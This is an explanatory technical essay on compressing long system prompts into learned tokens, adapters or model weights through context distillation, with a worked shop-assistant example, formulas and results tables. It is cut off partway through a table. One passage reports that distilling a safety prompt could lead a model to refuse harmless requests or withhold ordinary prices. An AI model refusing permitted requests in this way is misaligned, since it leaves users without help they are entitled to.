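# Compressing long behavioral prompts into learned tokens, and what happens to control

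## What a behavioral prompt does and where its effect can be stored

A behavioral prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to tell a language model how to behave. It sets the tone of the replies, the tasks the model takes on and the subjects it must avoid, and it is usually a system prompt. *TyphoonMLA* (2025), a paper on faster attention, puts some of these prompts at tens of thousands of tokens once they include tool instructions, descriptions of programming interfaces and recent news. Prompt compression is the attempt to get the same behavior from something shorter. Training can move the prompt's effect into a few learned input vectors or into the model's own weights, so the developer can leave the text out. This saves computing time and memory, but people can no longer check the instructions by reading them.

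A customer-support assistant for an online shop might have a 2,000-token behavioral prompt that is mostly product background and sample replies but also contains five rules: reply in the customer's language, stay under 120 words, never reveal internal prices, refuse legal advice, and hand angry customers to a human. These rules differ in when they apply and how easy they are to check. The language rule matters in every conversation, the price rule only when somebody asks about prices. Anyone can check the word limit by counting, but the rule about angry customers depends on a judgment of the customer's mood.

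### From prompt to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand, set during training. From the embeddings of all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The serving software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where the condition is all the earlier text.

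The behavioral prompt is part of that condition. If x is the customer's message and y the reply, the model gives p(y | x) without the prompt and p(y | prompt, x) with it. The probability of a whole reply is the product over its tokens:

p(y | prompt, x) = p(y₁ | prompt, x) · p(y₂ | prompt, x, y₁) · …

A behavioral prompt does not change the model's weights, so a written rule cannot strictly forbid anything. The rule holds to the extent that it makes replies that break it improbable.

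The shift comes about through attention. Inside the model the embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every token's vector yields three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the attention step compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Zhao and Flanigan (2026), in *Read Once, Answer Many*, write this as

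O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the mask M blocks attention to later tokens. When the model computes the first word of a reply to a Spanish customer, the language rule contributes its keys and values to the sum, and Spanish words become more probable. The prompt has no other route to the reply. Anything that led to the same attention outputs, or nearly the same, would have the same effect, which is why a shorter substitute is possible at all.

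### What a long prompt costs

Serving software handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the whole input through the model at once and stores each token's keys and values from every layer in the key-value cache. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything in the cache. In *PrefixBench-H100*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) measured prefill time for a prompt almost exactly as long as the support assistant's, sending requests one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 GPU. A 2,048-token prefix raised the median wait for the first token from 25 to 92 milliseconds. They found growth close to linear up to 8,192 tokens, although the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives this quadratic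 growth as one reason for shortening prompts.

Dong and colleagues also point to the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. How much this limit matters depends on the model. The support prompt would fill 6 percent of the window of about 32,000 tokens on the model that Shewale and colleagues used. It would fill 0.2 percent of a million-token window, which most current Claude models have, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

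With prefix caching, the server computes the prompt's keys and values once and reuses them for every request that begins with the same text. This works because the mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the prompt's keys and values are the same whatever the customer writes. Caching leaves the outputs unchanged, and *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes it as "almost a free lunch". In the H100 test, it cut the wait for the first token from 92 to 37 milliseconds, removing about 55 of the 67 milliseconds that the prefix had added.

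Caching also lowers the price of a long prompt. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, a million requests with the 2,000-token prompt cost $16,000 in input tokens for the prompt alone. If every request finds the prompt in the cache, those tokens cost $400, plus the charge for rewriting the cache when it expires after five minutes or an hour. A customer who pays these rates and caches the prompt can save little more by compressing it.

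Prefix caching shortens prefill but not the generation of new tokens, according to an older vLLM guide, so it helps the hardware's operator little when answers are long. Ordinary attention code still has to read the prompt's whole cache from memory for each customer at each generated token. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports a cache of about 557 megabytes for 3,800 tokens on a model with 4 billion parameters. Cache size grows in proportion to prompt length, so the support prompt would take up some 290 megabytes. With 100 customers in one batch, the reads add up to 29 gigabytes per step and take about 7 milliseconds at the H100's full memory bandwidth, before the model has read anything the customers wrote. Shopify, which has replaced a prompt of about 6,000 tokens with 1,500 learned ones in production, gives this as its reason for compressing as well as caching.

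Better attention code weakens the case for compression. *Hydragen* (2024) processes the queries of all requests in a batch together, which removes the repeated reads of the shared text, and *GraniKV* (2026) reads the shared prefix once per step however many requests there are. Zhao and Flanigan applied the same idea to many questions about one long document. Their method ran 3.7 times as fast as a standard engine with prefix caching on an A100 GPU, but only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast on models with grouped-query attention, where several queries share one set of keys and values and the cache is already smaller. The case for compression is therefore strongest on a busy server that runs plain prefix caching, and for operators with many different prompts, since each cached prompt takes up additional memory.

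### Distillation and KL divergence

To replace a prompt, a developer needs a measure of how far the replacement falls short, and a way to reduce the gap. Distillation provides both. In general, a teacher model produces probabilities and training adjusts a student until its probabilities match. In prompt compression the teacher and the student are usually the same model under two conditions: the teacher runs with the full prompt, the student with the compressed form or with no prompt at all. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as

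D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

with P here for the teacher, Q for the student, and the sum running over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a customer writes to the support assistant in Spanish and, for simplicity, that the reply can begin in only three ways. The probabilities below are invented.

| First token | Teacher, with prompt | Student before training | Student after training |
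|---|---|---|---|
| "Hola" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| "Hello" | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| "Hi" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Before training, with natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.35) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.05) = 0.365 − 0.118 − 0.018 = 0.229. After training it is 0.003. The order of the two distributions matters, since putting the untrained student first gives 0.319 instead of 0.229. With the teacher first, each token is weighted by the teacher's probability, so the divergence rises most when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high one.

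Training minimizes the average of this quantity over many messages. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, write the loss for context distillation, in which the student has no prompt, as

loss = average over x of D( p(y | prompt, x) ‖ p_student(y | x) )

The teacher supplies the model answers, so no human has to write them. But a low average divergence can hide a broken rule. Suppose the teacher declines to reveal an internal price with probability 0.99 and the student does so with probability 0.13. If the only alternative is to reveal the price, the divergence for that message is about 2. If one customer in a thousand asks such a question, the failure adds about 0.002 to the average, which is less than the harmless remainder in the Spanish greeting.

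The same loss can train different things, depending on which numbers the developer allows to change. The developer can train a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, while the model's weights stay fixed. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced this method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They added a block of p trainable vectors to the input embeddings and updated only that block. On a model with 11 billion parameters, a five-vector soft prompt had 20,480 trainable numbers per task, against 11 billion for a separate copy of the model. The vectors need not match the embedding of any word, which makes them less constrained than text but also hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues could not interpret what theirs had learned, apart from traces of the class labels used to initialize them. They trained the vectors on labeled examples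 of a task. Wingate and colleagues instead trained them to minimize the KL divergence from the model's own output under a written prompt.

### Where the effect can reside

A behavior can be stored in several places, including text prompts and soft prompts. These places differ in who can read the instructions, turn them off or change them.

| Place | Who can read it | How to switch it off | How to edit it |
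|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone who has the prompt | Leave it out | Change the words |
| Cached activations | Nobody directly; the owner of the text can read the text | Drop the cache | Change the text and repeat the prefill |
| Learned input tokens | Nobody directly | Leave them out | Train them again |
| Adapter | Nobody directly | Unload it | Train it again |
| Full weights | Nobody directly | Load the earlier model | Train the model again |
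| Control tokens from pretraining | Anyone who knows the labels, as far as the labels are accurate | Leave the token out or supply another | Relabel the data and train the model again |

Cached activations are the most faithful substitute for a prompt because they are the keys and values the model computes from it. A server normally keeps them in memory for a short time, but *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* treats them as a file that one party could produce and others could use. The recipient would have the effect of the instructions without their wording. Mu and colleagues train a model to condense a prompt into a few gist tokens, and store the shorter set of activations computed at those tokens.

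Learned input tokens don't change the model for other users, and switching them off is as easy as deleting a line of text. However, they require access to the model. Shopify, for instance, writes its vectors into the model's embedding matrix and registers the new tokens with the tokenizer. Someone who can only send text to a hosted model can't do this.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. It is not obvious that weights, whether in an adapter or in the model itself, can take over from a prompt, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that for a single token they can do so exactly. In the simplest case, let a be the output of the attention step without the prompt, a + δ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix after attention. Now remove the prompt and add to W the matrix

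ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), which is the result the prompt would have produced. But a and δ change from token to token, so each token needs a different ΔW for an exact match. A single fixed change to the weights can only approximate them all.

The approximation works better for some instructions than for others. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) used sample inputs to fit a fixed correction for a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. On addition and multiplication, the corrected model without the prompt was as accurate as the original with it. When rewriting toxic sentences, it left 6.2 percent of them toxic, against 6.7 percent with the prompt, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites (a similarity score of 62 against 68). On naming a country's capital, accuracy fell from 79.0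 percent with the prompt to 47.6 percent with the correction. None of these tasks resembles a set of five rules, some of which apply only to certain customers. The mathematics suggests that such conditional rules are harder to capture in one fixed correction, because the correction they need varies more with the input.

Conversion also works in the other direction. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turns a finished weight update into a vector that the software adds to the model's internal outputs at every token position. Accuracy is nearly identical, and the model's weights stay unchanged. Developers therefore have some choice about where to store a behavior, and they can change it later.

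Preference fine-tuning also stores its result in the weights, but it does not start from a prompt. People or another model compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgments, then optimizes the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". The shop could well get short, polite replies this way, but it would have a collection of comparisons instead of a text that states the five rules, and no teacher to measure the result against.

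Control tokens are introduced earliest, during the model's training. A developer attaches labels such as "good" or "bad" to the training text, then later includes a label in the input to request text of that kind. Wingate and colleagues count this tagging among the established ways to reduce toxic output. At run time a control token works like any other input token, and its name gives some indication of its meaning. But the label must be chosen before training, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to have one for a particular shop's internal prices.

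### What counts as control

Developers who say a prompt gives them control over a model tend to mean several things at once. For the support assistant, controllability consists of four properties that a tester can check separately.

To check that each rule still holds after compression, the tester sends messages that bring that rule into play, such as a question about wholesale prices or a complaint in Portuguese, and scores that rule alone. The tester then compares the score with the full written prompt's score on the same messages, not with perfect compliance, because even the full prompt only makes compliance more likely and will sometimes fail.

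The behavior can be turned on and off. The assistant follows the rules when the compressed form is in place, and removing it restores the outputs the model gave before compression. Removing learned tokens always does this because training them leaves the model's weights unchanged. With a fully retrained model, the operator can restore the earlier outputs only if they kept a copy of the old model.

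Behaviors can be combined. Suppose the shop adds a second instruction for the holiday season, to mention the extended return period. In a text prompt, this takes one more sentence. If the prompt is compressed, the tester has to check whether a separately trained token for the new instruction works alongside the original token, and whether all five original rules still hold when both are used.

Finally, an auditor may have to work out which rules a running system follows without seeing the developer's notes. If the system uses a text prompt, the auditor can read it and learn at least what the developer asked for. With a learned token, the auditor has only a vector of several thousand numbers and what they can infer from the model's behavior.

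## Distilling the prompt into the model's weights

Context distillation removes the prompt from the input and puts its effect in the model's weights. The server then has no prompt to process, cache or read from memory, so no other form of compression takes less compute or memory to run. But the developer can no longer remove or rewrite the five rules without changing the weights.

### The procedure

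The developer first collects queries like those the shop's customers send, for example from old support chats. If no queries exist yet because the prompt is new, a language model can write some. In *Prompt Injection* (2022), titled before the term was used for an attack on language models, Choi, Jo and colleagues trained a generator on existing tasks to produce plausible inputs for a given prompt, then distilled the prompt on those inputs.

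The choice of queries matters because a rule changes the teacher's replies only where it applies. Ordinary chats contain few questions about internal prices, so the developer has to add some, along with requests for legal advice and angry complaints. Some queries can also do harm. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta distilled a safety prompt into Llama 2-Chat on adversarial queries only, because distilling it on helpful ones could make the answers worse and lead the model to refuse harmless requests. A support assistant could likewise start withholding ordinary retail prices, which is a reason to check the teacher's replies to harmless price questions before training on them.

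Next, the teacher answers every query with the full prompt. The developer can keep only the text of each reply (hard answers) or also the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible next tokens (full distributions). For the Spanish greeting in the earlier example, a hard answer records "Hola", while the full distribution also records the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Hard answers are easy to store and work with any fine-tuning service. Full distributions carry more information per reply but take up a lot of memory, since every token of every reply needs its own list of probabilities and a vocabulary can have 100,000 entries. Developers therefore keep an approximation, such as the 50 most probable tokens.

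Finally, the developer trains the student on the same queries without the prompt. With full distributions, the loss is the KL loss given earlier, written out token by token:

loss(θ) = average over x and y of Σₜ D( p(· | prompt, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where x is a query, y the teacher's reply and θ the student's weights. With hard answers it is

loss(θ) = average over x and y of −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

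If the replies are random samples from the teacher, the two losses differ on average only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on θ. Both therefore have the same minimum, but sampled replies give a noisier estimate of the gradient. The prompt must be absent from the student's input during training. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) left it in during training and removed it only afterwards, and the model performed close to randomly.

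The developer also chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses an adapter that adds the product BA of two thin matrices to each weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

*Tutorial 406*, published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to model training, goes through these steps on a very small scale. Its prompt has about 245 words of rules for naming the language of a text. The teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, labeled 12 sentences and got 10 right, mistaking Turkish for English and Urdu for Arabic. After ten training steps on these hard labels with a rank-32 adapter, the student labeled 12 new sentences without the prompt. It also got 10 right and made the same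 two mistakes. The tutorial gives no score for the untrained model without the prompt, so the student might have gotten some of the ten right without distillation. The copied mistakes are the more useful result. Because the student will copy the prompt's failures, a developer should test the prompt rule by rule before distilling it.

Twelve sentences are far too few in practice, and the company's production recipe uses 2,100. Prompts with nested conditions need many more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained models on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples of an agent following a business policy. People prepared the correct actions and reasoning in these examples, unlike the replies in ordinary distillation. Even so, the performance of one 32-billion-parameter model fell by up to 46 percent when the policy's if-else rules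 were nested three levels deep instead of one. Results improved when they first trained the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases that depended on its hardest conditions. The shop's rule about angry customers is a condition of this kind, though a shallow one.

### The first use: a helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted a general language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and they started with the simplest method they could think of, a prompt made up of about 4,600 words of sample conversations with such an assistant. The prompt used up much of the context window, so they trained the model to act the same way without it. They did this by minimizing the KL divergence from the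 prompted model, storing that model's 50 most probable tokens at each position.

The distilled model came close to matching the prompted one. People who compared their replies preferred the prompted model's about 53 percent of the time. Askell and colleagues also looked for a loss of general ability, which they called an alignment tax. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, both the prompt and its distilled version slightly reduced accuracy. On coding problems, the written prompt made small models worse and the largest ones better. Overall, they found that such interventions do not compromise the performance of large models.

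This was encouraging for a prompt that sets a general character. But it is weak evidence about a prompt like the shop's, because a comparison of whole replies can miss the loss of a rarely used rule, just as an average divergence can.

### A general framework

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the method into a general framework. The developer supplies a distribution of inputs, a template that turns each input x into the teacher's prompt, a second template for the student's prompt, and a function f that extracts the part of the teacher's output that the student should reproduce. The student then minimizes

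loss = average over x and y of −log p_student( f(y) | student template(x) )

where y is the teacher's output for the teacher template, and the teacher's weights stay fixed. Anthropic's version is the special case in which the student gets the bare input and f keeps everything.

The extractor f lets the student skip steps that the teacher writes out. The support assistant's teacher could reason about whether a customer is angry before it replies, and f would pass on only the reply. Snell and colleagues tested this on eight-digit addition with a small model. The teacher added step by step and got 93 percent right. Distillation raised the student's accuracy from 0 to 95 percent, even though the student had to give the sum directly.

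Their main result for instructions comes from ten language tasks. The teacher was an 11-billion-parameter model that received a task description with two good and two bad examples, while the student received only the input. The score was Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between an output and a reference answer. The teacher scored 43.4, and the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The share of the prompt's effect recovered is therefore

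(34.7 − 9.0) / (43.4 − 9.0) = 25.7 / 34.4 ≈ 75 percent

with 11.1 times fewer tokens at run time. This is an average over tasks. A student that recovered three quarters of every instruction and one that recovered most instructions fully and lost the rest could arrive at the same figure.

Snell and colleagues also distilled a single rule of the kind found in behavioral prompts, which was to end a movie review on a positive note. The average sentiment score, as judged by GPT-3 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.24 to 0.96, slightly above the teacher's 0.94. Distillation worked less well for prompts that each stated one changed fact and told the model to leave other facts alone. The teacher applied these instructions too widely, and the student did so even more. On questions about neighboring facts that should have stayed the same, the model preferred the correct answer 80 percent of the time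 before distillation and without the prompt. This fell to 58 percent with the prompt and 48 percent after distillation.

The framework also covers several prompts, or a prompt that grows. In simultaneous distillation, the developer trains on the sum of the losses for all the prompts, which works even when the prompts are too long to fit together in one context window. In sequential distillation, the developer distills the prompts one at a time, starting each round from the weights the last one produced. Recursive distillation, which Snell and colleagues credit to Choi and colleagues, does the same but also uses each round's finished student as the teacher for the next.

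When the shop adds its holiday instruction, the original model can serve as teacher only if its prompt includes the five old rules as well as the new sentence. Without the old rules, its replies will ignore them, and training on those replies will pull the student away from the rules. In the recursive version, the teacher already has the old rules in its weights and needs only the new sentence. But whatever the first round lost is missing from that teacher too, and later rounds cannot restore it.

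### Training on the student's own replies

In all of these versions, the teacher writes the training replies. In use, the student has to continue its own text, which may begin in ways the teacher's never would. Suppose the student starts a reply with "Our wholesale price is". The prompted teacher almost never produces these words, so its replies contain no example of how to recover from them. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

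Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the replies instead. In each training step the student answers a query without the prompt. The teacher then reads the query and the student's reply with the prompt in front and computes its own probabilities at every position. The loss is

loss(θ) = average over x and y of (1/|y|) Σₜ D( p_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_teacher(· | prompt, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

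where y is now the student's reply and |y| its length. If the student writes "wholesale" where the teacher considers it very unlikely, training lowers its probability at exactly that point. This makes each training step slower, since the student has to produce new replies throughout, whereas a developer can generate the teacher's replies once and reuse them. The developer still has to include queries about internal prices, because the student will not make this mistake in answer to a question about delivery times.

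*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) suggests another advantage. In its experiments, the teacher's context included a worked solution to a problem, which was wrong in some runs. A model fine-tuned on the wrong solution imitates all of it, including the errors. When the teacher instead scores the student's own tokens, most tokens get nearly the same target whether the solution is right or wrong.

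The loss also reverses the KL divergence, putting the student first. This weights each token by the student's probability, so the divergence is large when the student often does something the teacher hardly ever does. In the earlier example, where the teacher declines to reveal an internal price with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.13, the divergence is 2.0 with the teacher first and 3.6 with the student first. The reverse direction penalizes omissions less. If the teacher opens half its Spanish replies with "Hola" and half with "Buenos días", and the student says "Hola" 99 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.6 with the teacher first and 0.6 with the student first. The reverse direction therefore suits prohibitions. It preserves variety less well, but variety matters less for a support assistant.

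Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful, using the same model as teacher and student. They compared the result with standard context distillation, which uses the teacher's replies and puts the teacher first in the divergence. The figures are percent accuracy on about 500 test questions per task.

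| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Standard distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

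On-policy distillation did better in five of the six cases and about equally well in the sixth. Ye and colleagues changed both the source of the replies and the divergence, so it is unclear which change helped. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) explains that the two choices are independent.

More surprisingly, every student in the table beat the model with the prompt. On medical questions, the larger Llama student recovered 218 percent of the prompt's effect. A student that only imitated its teacher would not normally gain that much, so something besides the prompt must have raised the scores. The students practiced on questions from the same datasets as the test. Ye and colleagues also picked the three checkpoints with the highest test accuracy and averaged those, which inflates the score of any method whose accuracy fluctuates during training.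 Without a prompt, the smaller Llama model scored 30.7 percent, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions and suggests that many of its answers were not in the required format. Much of its gain may come from better formatting.

A later study, *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports less favorable results. It repeated on-policy distillation on both tasks with prompts optimized for each model, and averaged the last three checkpoints instead of the best three. On the three models in the table, the students recovered between 35 and 112 percent of the prompt's effect, and only one of the six students did better than its prompted teacher. On a newer model, Qwen3 8B, the prompts added less than one point, and distillation lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on the medical task and 0.8 on the safety task.

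The evidence on forgetting is mixed too. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into one with 3 billion and also tested the student on medical questions. With on-policy training, its medical accuracy held steady, about 4 points above that of a student trained by standard distillation. Wang and colleagues trained the larger Llama model on-policy with the medical prompt and found that its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially as training went on. They trained for 100 steps rather than 50, which may explain part of the difference. A developer therefore cannot assume that on-policy training protects abilities unrelated to the prompt.

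Both system prompts are also short, at under 200 words. The scores measure whether the final answer is right. The safety prompt, for example, also tells the model to separate opinion from fact and to discuss emotional tone, but nobody checked whether the students still did so.

### What happens to control

When the rules are in the full weights, the developer has no token to remove, so the model applies them to every request. This includes requests from the shop's staff, who may need to ask about internal prices. The shop has to run a second model for them, whereas with a text prompt the developer would just give the staff tool a different prompt.

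Changing a rule is also much more work. With a text prompt, a developer can raise the word limit from 120 to 150 by editing one number. With a distilled model, the developer has to make that edit in the teacher's prompt, generate new replies and train again. The developer then has to test all five rules, because retraining changes weights that the other four also depend on. Preference fine-tuning has the same drawback.

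Sending the new rule to the distilled model as text is a shortcut, but its safety depends on how the model reacts to instructions on top of those in its weights, and the findings conflict. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) distilled prompts into LoRA adapters and then put the same prompt back in front of the input. This often strengthened the prompt's effect, and on some math and coding tests the model did better than the original model with the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the prompt made the model worse in 8 of their 14 configurations. The smaller Llama model answered 74.8 percent of the medical questions correctly after distillation, but only 65.3 percent when it received the prompt again. This is probably because their loss trains the model only without the prompt, but that can be only part of the explanation, since the same is true of Bhargava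 and colleagues' loss. The two studies also differ in that Bhargava and colleagues trained adapters on the teacher's replies, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on the student's, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy. They add a term to the loss that penalizes the student when its output with the prompt departs from its output without it:

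extra loss = β · D( p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | prompt, x) )

Training holds the first distribution fixed and moves the second toward it. β was 0.5 in most runs. The smaller Llama model then scored 74.7 percent without the prompt and 75.3 percent with it. However, the term trains the model to ignore a prompt already distilled into its weights. A developer who later edits the word limit in the prompt would need to check that the model does not ignore the edit too.

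An adapter restores part of the lost control. *RoDeL* (2026), which distills documents rather than rules, starts with an adapter that adds zero to a frozen base model, so training begins from exactly the original behavior. Unloading the adapter later restores that behavior exactly. The shop could use one adapter for customers and run the staff tool on the base model, with a single copy of the large weights in memory. If the developer merges BA into W to save computation, however, the adapter can no longer be unloaded.

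Adapters can also make the strength of a prompt adjustable. Bhargava and colleagues distilled an instruction to be always sad and measured how negative the replies were. Negativity rose smoothly during training from the level without the prompt to the level with it, so they could stop early to get a model that was only somewhat sad. Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell by at most 3.4 percent. Partial strength could be useful for the shop's tone, but a model that followed the price rule at half strength would sometimes reveal prices.

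Editing an adapter still takes training, but the developer can start again from the untouched base model with the new prompt, so the weights keep no trace of the old word limit. Researchers have also trained networks that generate an adapter directly from a text, which could shorten retraining. The developer still can't access a single rule separately, because all five are in the same matrices and can be unloaded only together.

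Liu and colleagues build a switch differently, by leaving a short identifier in the prompt, such as a policy number. They train the model to follow the policy when the identifier is present, and a routing system supplies the right one for each request. This uses a few tokens and lets one set of weights serve several policies. The switch works only if the model relies on the identifier, and Snell and colleagues' experiment with numbered tasks showed that a student may rely on the subject of the input instead.

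## Distilling one prompt into one or a few learned tokens

A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the behavior can still be turned on or off, unlike with weight distillation. But a few trained input vectors must replace everything the written prompt contributed, and published results differ widely on how many are needed. Dong and colleagues replaced prompts of up to about 3,000 tokens with a single vector, while Shopify lost quality when it used fewer than one vector for every four tokens.

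### The first compressed prompts

Wingate and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and tested it on four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They minimized the KL loss given earlier, but trained only the input vectors and used random passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Training one soft prompt took 75,000 steps, or one to four hours on a single GPU. The divergence fell steadily as they added vectors, and it was similar on small and large models with the same number of vectors.

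One experiment tested what a soft prompt loses as it gets shorter. A paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel, was compressed into soft prompts of different lengths, and the largest model was asked questions about it. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of vectors decreased. It fell less on questions about themes that run through the paragraph than on questions about details mentioned only once.

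The loss is probably the cause, for the same reason that average divergence can be low even when a price rule is broken. The couple's love of travel affects the probability of many continuations, but their never having visited Africa affects very few. Training on random text adds to the problem, since hardly any passage in the Pile contains a request for a shop's wholesale prices. Later methods train on the kind of queries that users send.

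Losing detail does little harm when a prompt has only one theme. Wingate and colleagues put together about 900 tokens of racist, sexist and vulgar text, along with a second set of polite sentences, and used the two to make a model less toxic. For each candidate token they computed its probability after the polite text (p⁺) and after the toxic text (p⁻), then multiplied the model's ordinary probability by

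(p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻))^ω

where ω sets the strength of the effect. Nearly all the compressed versions reduced toxicity at least as well as the full texts, and a single vector was often best. Wingate and colleagues call this result "not well understood" and suggest that the smallest soft prompts keep only the essential attribute, toxicity. They also warn against using the method in products that cannot tolerate any toxic output, because some always remained.

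### A single token for a whole prompt

Dong and colleagues built on *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), which showed that a single trained input vector, called a memory token, can make a frozen model reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens. A memory token is a poor substitute for a system prompt because it makes the model recite the text, which a model does not normally do after reading a prompt. In effect, the vector combines the content of the text with an instruction to repeat it.

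Dong and colleagues separate the two by training a second token that carries only the instruction. This reconstruction token, r, makes the model repeat whatever text X comes before it:

loss_r = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | X, r, x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

They train r once for each model, on about a gigabyte of text, and then leave it fixed. Next comes the token that will replace the prompt, which they call the Behavior-Equivalent Token, here b. Its first objective is that b followed by r should make the model write out the prompt's tokens s₁, s₂ and so on:

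loss_recon = −Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | b, r, s₁…sⱼ₋₁)

Since r already supplies the instruction to repeat, b only has to supply the content, as the prompt's own text would in that position.

The second objective is the usual distillation loss, here with b in the student's input and an average over the T positions in the teacher's answer a to a user's query q:

loss_distill = (1/T) Σₜ D( p_τ(· | prompt, q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ‖ p_τ(· | b, q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) )

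The subscript τ is a temperature, set to 2, which takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The teacher's 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for "Hola", "Hello" and "Hi" become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the less likely tokens have more influence on training. The combined loss is

loss = 0.1 · loss_recon + 0.9 · loss_distill

Each training step computes both parts and changes only b. After training, the developer discards r and puts b before the user's message in the model's input. Results were good with any distillation weight of about 0.5 or more.

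Dong and colleagues tested the method on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two kinds of prompt. The role-play prompts describe the personas and ways of speaking of 95 characters, and average about 337 tokens. Their score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged better than a reference answer written by GPT-4. The other prompt, for the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, consists mostly of worked examples and has about 1,584 tokens. Its score is the percentage of correct answers. The soft prompt in the table is also a single token, but it was trained on reference answers instead of the teacher's probabilities.

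| Task and model | No prompt | Full prompt | Memory token | Soft prompt | Behavior-Equivalent Token | Percent of full-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, Llama 3.2 1B | 17.7 | 47.6 | 0.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 98.2 |
| Role-play, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 65.4 | 18.1 | 36.8 | 66.5 | 101.7 |
| Role-play, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4 | 69.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 66.2 | 95.5 |
| Role-play, Qwen3 4B | 38.8 | 94.5 | 52.2 | 65.5 | 92.9 | 98.3 |
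| Math, Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0 | 43.6 | 2.3 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 98.6 |
| Math, Llama 3.2 3B | 70.2 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 59.8 | 74.4 | 100.1 |
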